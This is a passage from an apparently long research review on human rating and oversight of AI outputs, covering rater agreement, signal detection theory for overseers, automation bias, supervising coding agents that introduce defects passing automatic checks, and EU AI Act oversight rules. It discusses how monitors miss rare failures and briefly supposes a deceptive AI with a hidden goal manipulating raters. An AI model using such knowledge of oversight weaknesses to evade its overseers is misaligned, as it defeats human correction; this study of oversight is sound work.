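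With crowd workers, researchers rely more on screening. In the privacy-policy study, 99 of 141 workers passed the screening questions. In *CWF* (2026), a study of popular science writing, researchers kept 540 of 585 questionnaires after removing incomplete or duplicate ones and checking for implausibly fast, identical or contradictory answers. They did this before learning which system had produced each text, so they couldn't choose exclusions that favoured their own system.

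Screening raters by their agreement with experts is riskier when the question is about values, because it could raise agreement simply by removing everyone on one side of a reasonable dispute.

### How much do raters agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common, because two careless raters who nearly always choose that label will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

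κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. In this invented example, two people rate 100 sentences:

| | Second rater: accurate | Second rater: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: accurate | 80 | 8 |
| First rater: inaccurate | 7 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 85% of sentences. The first rater says "accurate" 88% of the time and the second 87%, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78, and kappa is only 0.31. If they had agreed on 43 accurate and 42 inaccurate sentences, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.70. The low kappa in the first case is a useful warning for anyone looking for rare failures, because the raters agreed on only five of the 20 sentences that at least one of them called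 inaccurate.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

High agreement does not establish that raters are right. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of AI outputs and all chose the same label for 70, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.77 between pairs of raters. The researchers conclude that the labels are objectively decidable and not a matter of taste. That conclusion is too strong, because people can also agree when they share a taste or a mistake. Disagreement is more informative about accuracy. If a question has one right answer and two raters disagree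 on 15% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy can't exceed 92.5%.

Researchers should also say whether a reliability figure describes individual raters or their average. In *CWF*, alpha between individuals was about 0.79, but the reliability of the average rating was about 0.97. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rater. Ten raters with an individual reliability of only 0.5 produce an average with a reliability of 0.91. But averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, so if all ten prefer confident-sounding answers, their average will be very reliable and have the same bias.

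### When disagreement isn't error

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the item differently, make careless mistakes, or find several labels reasonable but have to choose one.

Forcing raters to choose one label when more than one is reasonable can make a good AI rater look bad. Suppose 30% of people consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless and 40% think either label is reasonable. If everyone in the last group picks "harmless" when forced to choose, 70% of the labels will be "harmless". An AI rater that also finds both labels reasonable, but picks "toxic" in such cases, will seem to disagree with most people. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every reasonable label, or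 adding a "maybe" option for cases where both apply. When they evaluated five commercial models as raters of toxicity, the model selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method.

The "maybe" option seems to conflict with Hagendorff and Fabi's advice to leave out the midpoint. Both can be right, since a middle answer can express real ambiguity or let a rater avoid a decision. Asking for all reasonable labels is probably safer, because a rater has to explicitly endorse both "toxic" and "harmless" to express ambiguity.

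Any remaining disagreement between raters doesn't necessarily reflect differences in their personal values. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted one common set of preferences to each type of evaluator and measured the variation left over. It was 1.25 for people and 0.32 for GPT-4o, as one would expect if preferences differ from person to person. But it was 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70b, which is also a single model, so variation of that size can arise without any differences between individuals. Asking the same people to rate some items twice would help test whether values explain the disagreement, because a stable difference in values should appear both times.

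### Pooling several raters

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine ratings, and it works best when raters make different mistakes. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters of about that accuracy gained only 5.5 points from majority voting, so they must often have misjudged the same sentences, and more votes would do little for those.

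A weighted vote gives better raters more influence. If errors are independent and a rater is right with probability p, the best weight for a two-way choice is log(p / (1 − p)). One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. Researchers could use a rater's stated confidence as p, but only if it is well calibrated. Hagendorff and Fabi note that Stiennon and colleagues (2020) got no improvement in training from removing low-confidence ratings of summaries, though removal is cruder than weighting.

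Researchers can also estimate raters' reliability from the ratings themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) starts with estimates of the true labels, calculates how often each rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie, and uses these rates to improve the estimates, repeating the process until the estimates stabilize. This can identify careless raters without any reference labels, but it relies on raters making mistakes independently. If most raters share a misconception, the method will classify the few who are right as unreliable.

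Raters can also discuss an item before they rate it. Hagendorff and Fabi report that in the work by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summaries before discussion and 95% after. They warn that the increase may reflect a desire to conform. To find out whether people persuaded one another with good reasons, a study could record private ratings before and after the discussion and score both against reference labels.

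The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project leaves most of these issues open. In *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks whether a model becomes better aligned if developers give less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to poorly calibrated raters. It also asks whether pooling and discussion improve alignment, and whether extra time to reflect is worth the loss of training data. AISI cites evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, and theoretical work suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard items. Nobody has established whether raters of AI outputs divide their time this way.

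For these questions, AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that people could in principle know. This lets researchers measure accuracy, but it leaves out disputes about values, which may have no correct answer even with a better pooling method.

### What does HCI add to alignment research?

In a survey of six interfaces, Shi argues that alignment researchers wrongly treat the interface as an implementation detail. One example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so each task produced much more data. However, the developers had to change the training procedure because comparisons from one ranking are highly correlated. Another interface lets raters compare whole groups of behaviours. The survey describes how the interfaces differ but doesn't measure which produces the most accurate feedback.

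In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) apply a classic HCI idea to AI alignment: the "gulf of evaluation" between what a system shows and what its user needs to understand. They use the term "evaluation alignment" for designing a model or interface so that people can verify and understand its output. They accept that this may be very hard. For example, twelve referees spent four years checking a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and couldn't certify that the proof was correct.

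Jessica Hullman, who studies how people interact with data and models, is more doubtful about what HCI can add to rating tasks. In a post on a statistics blog, she argues that psychophysics and decision science probably have more relevant work on getting information from raters, and that machine learning researchers could often solve such problems themselves. She sees HCI's main contribution as its practice of studying what different people need before deciding what to build. That could mean rethinking the whole project, which she thinks few alignment researchers have an incentive to do. Commenters quoted an HCI paper that says alignment is already part of the field's work and suggests that the term "alignment" may be unnecessary.

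Another commenter replied that the interface is only one place where an advanced AI could fail. If a model had a hidden goal and could manipulate people, a clearer screen might not help. Terry and colleagues leave deceptive AI outside their scope, so their framework doesn't cover this case.

The experiments on layout and claims show that a screen's design can change ratings by several percentage points, which supports a narrower case for HCI. They provide little evidence about tasks where the AI knows more than the rater. For the DxHF study, Shi and colleagues removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether splitting an answer into claims helps people judge answers they couldn't have written themselves.

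## What do human factors research and work psychology say about oversight workflows?

A rater comparing two finished answers has everything on the screen and can take time to decide. Supervising a running system is harder, because the supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and intervene before it causes harm. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as aircraft and power plants, have examined this kind of job for decades. Work psychologists study what motivates people to do it well.

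*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, overseers need access to the relevant information and must detect and correctly interpret the warning signs in it. To intervene well, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that would reduce the risk. A person who correctly judges that an output is dangerous can still fail as an overseer if the system has already acted on it.

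Oversight can also happen over different timescales. If an AI system looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist might correct a single report, while a safety officer might notice over several weeks that the system is becoming less accurate and have it retrained. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective if people take over when the AI fails or detect its errors. Oversight can therefore reduce harm without achieving complementarity, which they treat as the most demanding form of effectiveness.

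### Signal detection theory

An overseer who catches more bad outputs than another may be better at recognizing them, or may just be more willing to flag outputs. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, distinguishes these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect an AI system's errors.

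The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the rater has to set a threshold and flag everything above it. Flagging a bad output is a hit, and flagging a good one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of bad and good outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A rater with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging anything. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

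d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

In this invented example, 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the rater has a sensitivity of 2. The table shows the expected results for different criteria.

| Criterion | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
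|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 8.4 | 157 | 5% | 84.1% |
| Stricter (c = 1) | 5.0 | 23 | 18% | 97.2% |
| Most accurate (c = 2.3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% | 99.05% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The rater with the highest overall accuracy misses nine of the ten bad outputs, and hardly improves on someone who approves everything. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when failures are rare and serious. The best criterion depends on how common bad outputs are and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the share of bad outputs and correct decisions cost nothing, the rater should flag an output when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad output as from a good one, where

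β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. In the example, the neutral criterion is best if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stricter one is best if a miss is about 13 times as bad. These ratios are useful for writing instructions, because a rater told only to "be careful" doesn't know how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss.

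Changing the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas higher sensitivity can reduce both. With a sensitivity of 3, the rater could catch about eight bad outputs with only 23 false alarms. To get this improvement, a developer has to give raters better evidence or training, or find better raters.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the theory to unfair outputs, where researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Without an agreed standard, an overseer who applies a reasonable standard that differs from the researchers' would seem to have low sensitivity.

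*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the theory to test five AI models as overseers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, and evidence of the error was always available. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about the checks it claimed to have made. Across the five models, the hit rate was at least 99% at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, more detail raised false alarms from 58% to 96% of correct recommendations. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

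The two frontier models barely changed, and people might react differently to a detailed account, perhaps by relaxing. The result still matters for workflows in which an AI selects what people review, because an AI that flags outputs too readily could fill their queue with good ones.

### Rare failures and long shifts

A study that uses equal numbers of good and bad outputs could greatly overestimate how many failures people will catch in real work, even if they never get tired. In the example, a rater who wants to be right as often as possible catches 10% of the bad outputs when only 1% of outputs are bad. If half were bad, the same rater would use the neutral criterion and catch 84% of the bad outputs.

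People get tired, and Gaube and colleagues warn that they are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they struggle to stay vigilant. AISI lists a closely related problem in its research agenda, which is that human auditors may have to find rare failures in data that is nearly all fine. AISI is looking for ways to measure and reduce the resulting biases.

Signal detection theory can help researchers diagnose why a rater catches fewer problems as a shift goes on. Suppose the rater's hit rate falls from 84% to 50%. If the false-alarm rate also falls, from 16% to 2%, sensitivity (d′) is still about 2 and the rater has only become more reluctant to flag. If the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, sensitivity has halved to about 1. Breaks are a more plausible remedy for lower sensitivity, while a reluctant rater may need a reminder of the consequences of misses.

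This diagnosis requires many known failures. Catching five of the ten bad outputs in the example is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so researchers can't learn much from ten. They could plant more by adding 42 known bad outputs to the 1,000. That would raise the bad share to 5%, and the rater who maximizes accuracy would catch about 32% of bad outputs instead of 10%. This calculation assumes an ideal rater, and real raters may respond less. The planted failures would have to resemble real ones, or raters would learn to recognize the plants.

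It is unclear how far results from baggage screening or aviation apply to AI outputs. At a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on human oversight, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new oversight problems are familiar from older research on automation (Langer, Dachselt et al., *Challenges of Human Oversight*). The arithmetic of rare failures applies in all these fields, and people can get bored watching an AI system just as they can watching a scanner.

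Hit rates from those fields are much less likely to carry over. A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, and a pilot can train for known faults, but someone who checks an AI system's proof or code may not recognize an error even after reading it closely. Sensitivity to such errors may be close to zero, in which case a more suspicious rater flags good outputs about as often as bad ones. Gaube and colleagues add that some warning signs in AI systems change over time or become visible only across many outputs. Raters would miss signs of the second kind if they checked each output in isolation, however carefully.

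### Automation bias

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It distinguishes this from anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

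Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The bias is hard to remove by telling people about it, because in their own experience the system is usually right.

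Some deference to an AI is also correct. Suppose an AI monitor with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion screens the 1,000 outputs first, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's. About one in 20 of the outputs it flags will be bad, compared with about one in 500 of those it passes. So the rater should need much less evidence to flag an output that the monitor flagged than one it passed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this reasoning to model how responsible people are for the decisions they make with such an aid.

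*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people adjust their criterion in the right direction but by less than they should, so they make too little use of the aid. The radiologists in the knee-scan study also relied on the AI too little. A designer who assumes that raters will trust the AI too much and makes them more sceptical could therefore worsen their decisions.

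Researchers can test whether people treat AI advice differently from human advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score. They randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. This design separates the effect of the label from that of the advice, which most comparisons of people with and without AI help can't do. It would work equally well for ratings of AI outputs.

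Sterz and colleagues discuss several remedies. People can make their own judgement before they see the AI's, or the interface can make them think about the case for some time first. Delaying the decision seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, but it makes people less willing to accept the system. Training with examples of the system's errors can help people recognize such errors. Making overseers accountable for their decisions may make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may override it less often, including when they should.

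The form of the AI's help may also affect the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people's criteria stay close to their unaided level when the AI helps them examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. Comparing accuracy alone can miss this difference.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or filling in web forms. A supervisor may see the agent's plan beforehand, approval requests while it works, and a log afterwards. The earlier example applies to approval requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are for dangerous actions, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion would let one or two dangerous actions through and block about 157 harmless ones. Many supervisors would presumably start approving requests more readily.

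For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. Some did this on purpose because the task was unimportant or the AI had done well before. Others didn't notice they had done it until something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that did not exist.

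The researchers then had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent wrote correct code, introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, or introduced one that made the checks fail. Every participant worked under all three conditions. Participants readily caught the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the ones that passed and were still highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that could have revealed the defect, or misinterpreted the evidence they had.

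The visible failures were easy to catch partly because an automatic check had already found them. The silent defects are closer to the problem human oversight is meant to solve, and greater suspicion would have helped people catch them only if it had led to different tests. Raters who miss defects but are confident in their judgment are also a problem for any scheme that gives more weight to confident raters.

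The researchers tracked participants' gaze, heart activity, typing and cursor movements, and recorded whether they found the defects. They warn against treating activity as evidence of oversight, because people can click and scroll without evaluating anything, or reason carefully while barely touching the keyboard. A developer who measured only how long supervisors spent on a log would struggle to tell these cases apart.

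Plans that merely seem plausible can also lead people to misplace their trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, 2025) found this in an experiment with 248 people and agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary.

Showing people a full log doesn't ensure that they catch an agent's errors either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long display of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Oversight was also difficult because people's ideas of a correct answer were subjective and could change. Some apparent failures of oversight may therefore be disagreements about the task,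 so a study should set the success criteria before anyone looks at the log.

An alternative is to involve people while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that divides spreadsheet work into steps that the user can inspect and change. Sixteen participants used both PISTA and a standard agent. Taking part in the work affected both the results and how well participants understood the task. The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight of such work requires active participation rather than better review afterwards. One small comparison with a single other agent does not support so strong a conclusion, and participating in every step would use up much of the time that an agent saves.

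People supervising agents that run for hours need to be able to leave and come back. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and steering several agents. In a small user study, the interface made the agents' activity easier to observe, but the study did not test live steering by people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that any such monitor faces the difficulty of distinguishing bad actions from merely unusual ones. If it alerts the supervisor to every unusual action, most alerts will probably be false alarms.

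### What overseers need from the job

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A person whose stop button is broken may lack this power. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and know what to do about it. The third is self-control, the ability to act on their decision. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An alert, well-informed supervisor might fail the fourth condition if their manager rewards them for approving outputs quickly.

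The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is sufficient. They help a designer work out why oversight might fail, but they can't show that it works. The most convincing evidence of epistemic access is that overseers catch errors, so the designer still needs to measure hits and false alarms.

Intentions and self-control depend partly on what the work is like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four co-design workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some said they felt useless or bored.

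The time limit allowed less than 15 seconds per answer, which was bound to make full regrading unattractive. But some participants also said the layout had put them back into their old grading habits. Two of the four groups therefore designed interfaces without an accept or reject decision for each answer. All the groups wanted to sort or filter the answers so they could focus on important cases, such as students who might fail because of an AI error. Participants also wanted to understand their role and the AI's weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other overseers.

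Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derived twelve design considerations from the model. For example, an interface can vary the kinds of items people check, show them what their corrections changed and let them decide which items to review first.

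These are sensible ideas for work that people do all day, but the workshops didn't measure whether any of them help people find errors, and some might make people worse at it. One group wanted a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a human-like AI might make overseers more biased. Some participants also preferred to check the easiest or most enjoyable answers, which may not be the ones most likely to contain errors. A study of work design should therefore measure motivation and detection separately, ideally over weeks, because boredom may not appear in a 20-minute session.

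At the Dagstuhl seminar, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law agreed that oversight depends on the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, and that organizations can improve it only by testing and revising it repeatedly. They suggested comparing interfaces by how often people detect and override errors, whether they follow the oversight procedure and how outcomes change over time.

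The seminar also led to a template by Gaube and colleagues for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. When they applied it to hiring, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Researchers can use the template to find such problems before running an experiment.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and that overseers must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The provider chooses suitable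 measures and either builds them into the system or gives the deployer instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act names automation bias as a risk and mentions no other psychological bias.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it doesn't directly regulate the rating of outputs for training, but the methods for testing oversight and rating are much the same.

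Critics object that a law can require oversight without making it work. Sterz and colleagues describe critics' concerns that little evidence shows people can reliably improve on AI decisions, and that a human overseer may mainly legitimize a flawed system. People may also be asked to supervise a system that a company bought because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. *AI CHAOS!* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) warns that poor oversight creates a false sense of safety, and Gaube and colleagues warn that it can leave people responsible for harm they had no power to prevent.

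This is a strong objection to assuming that oversight works because somebody has the job title, but a weaker one to oversight itself, since Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators found a system's errors. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes symbolic oversight from oversight that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

It is hard to show which kind an organization has. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive because people oversee AI in so many settings. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has training and a stop button, but the rater in the last row of the earlier table, who approves everything, could have both. To detect that rater, an auditor would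 need to plant known failures and count how many the rater stops.

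## Which forms of AI help make raters more accurate?

A rater who sees an AI's answer will probably do better on items where the AI is right and worse on items where it is wrong. An average hides this difference, so it is useful to report the two groups separately. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, and raters with its help are right on a share r of those and a share w of the rest, their overall accuracy is

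ar + (1 − a)w.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and raters change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, they need to correct more than 45% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI alone. Help that makes raters follow the AI more closely tends to make them change fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors. With an accurate AI, this can still improve their average accuracy.

### Explanations

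An explanation is supposed to help people notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that copying the AI was not the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

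On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them. The researchers had recalibrated the confidence scores for the review tasks, so a model's raw scores might help less.

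For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and they got feedback after every item, so they may have learned to trust the AI less. If so, explanations may do the most harm when raters can't spot the AI's mistakes themselves, which is also when they most need help.

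Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI on these items but did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because raters who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer.

### Making people think first

Explanations may fail because people don't read them carefully. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer. In the third, they saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

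In the experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its suggestions came with explanations in every design.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forced reflection, 8% with ordinary explanations and 49% with no AI. When the AI was right, the figures, calculated from the published averages, were about 67% with forced reflection, 72% with ordinary explanations and 40% with no AI. Forced reflection therefore reduced the harm from wrong AI advice, but probably also reduced the benefit from correct advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forced reflection (57%) as with ordinary explanations (56%), and the AI alone would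 have done much better than either.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a first judgement to a delay. A first judgement does have the practical advantage of recording what the rater thought before seeing the AI's answer.

Participants also found designs that force reflection more complex than ordinary explanations. People who trusted or liked their system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A developer who chooses the interface that raters prefer could therefore pick one that makes them easier to mislead.

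Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. This is true if an answer counts as correct only when both the ingredient and its replacement were right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy by this measure rose from 2% to 11% for these people and from 3% to 6% for the others. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, which was the part the AI had got wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

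### Making the AI's answer easier to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people are being reasonable when they ignore explanations, because they gain little from an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

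In five studies with 731 people, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide) but had no clear effect in smaller ones.

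Replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right...") raised over-reliance to about the same level as giving no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate might not be zero. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent, which suggests that how developers pay raters could matter as much as what they show them.

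Explanations are more useful to raters when they are easy to check. A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can check it by following it. For AI outputs, the closest equivalents are probably a test that faulty code fails or a quotation that settles a factual question. A paragraph arguing that a claim is true is less useful because the rater may need to check every statement in it.

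Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared two kinds of help for people judging whether claims are true. They gave 80 Prolific workers 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to judge. Some workers saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same paragraphs and was right 78% of the time.

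Overall, workers without help were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. Workers took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, workers with explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% with passages and 49% with no help.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and later ones write better explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with answers from newer systems, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The researchers asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

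The table shows how often people's final answers were right in the two experiments.

| Task | Help shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (2023) | None | 61% | 49% |
| Fact-checking (2023) | Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Fact-checking (2023) | Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Fact-checking (2023) | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| General knowledge (2025) | Answer only | 67% | 22% |
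| General knowledge (2025) | Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| General knowledge (2025) | Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| General knowledge (2025) | Answer, sources and explanation | 80% | 23% |

In both experiments, raters were more accurate with explanations than with sources when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. If their accuracy in each case stayed the same as the AI improved, explanations would give higher average accuracy than sources once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, based on the first experiment, or about 75%, based on the second.

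This is a weak argument for explanations, because an AI that good would do better by itself. At the rates in the first experiment, if the AI were right 95% of the time, raters with explanations would be right about 84% of the time and would correct only about a third of the AI's errors. If the developer wants raters to catch those errors, sources are the better choice.

Even with sources, people were not good at catching errors. In the fact-checking study, workers with passages were 54% accurate on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, which is close to guessing. The passages seem to have kept people from being misled without helping them much on these claims. One reason may be that the rater and the AI depended on the same search. GPT-3.5 was right 80% of the time when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and 68% of the time when they didn't, and workers with passages also did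 worse when evidence was missing. Better search could therefore help both, but a rater who sees only what the AI saw will tend to share its mistakes.

Scores in the 2025 experiment were very low partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right. As a result, wrong AI answers often agreed with a common misconception. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. But when the AI was wrong, sources still raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though about two thirds of their answers were wrong.

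Si and colleagues conclude that showing raters both passages and an explanation offers no advantage over passages alone, because the differences were not statistically significant. But with 16 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a useful gain. The figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 77% for the combination, higher than for either kind of help alone and close to GPT-3.5's own 78%. However, the combination took as long as passages alone, and raters caught fewer errors when the AI was wrong.

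People also notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In the fact-checking study, workers who saw explanations most often gave this as their reason for rejecting a wrong one. Kim and colleagues found less over-reliance when a wrong explanation was inconsistent. In one such explanation, the answer to the question about South America was "yes", but the figures put about half the population in Brazil.

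Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, however, and the researchers had not assigned inconsistencies at random, so the effect may come partly from other features of those three questions. The researchers suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users, which could help with current errors but would not help when a model argues consistently for a wrong answer.

### Stated uncertainty

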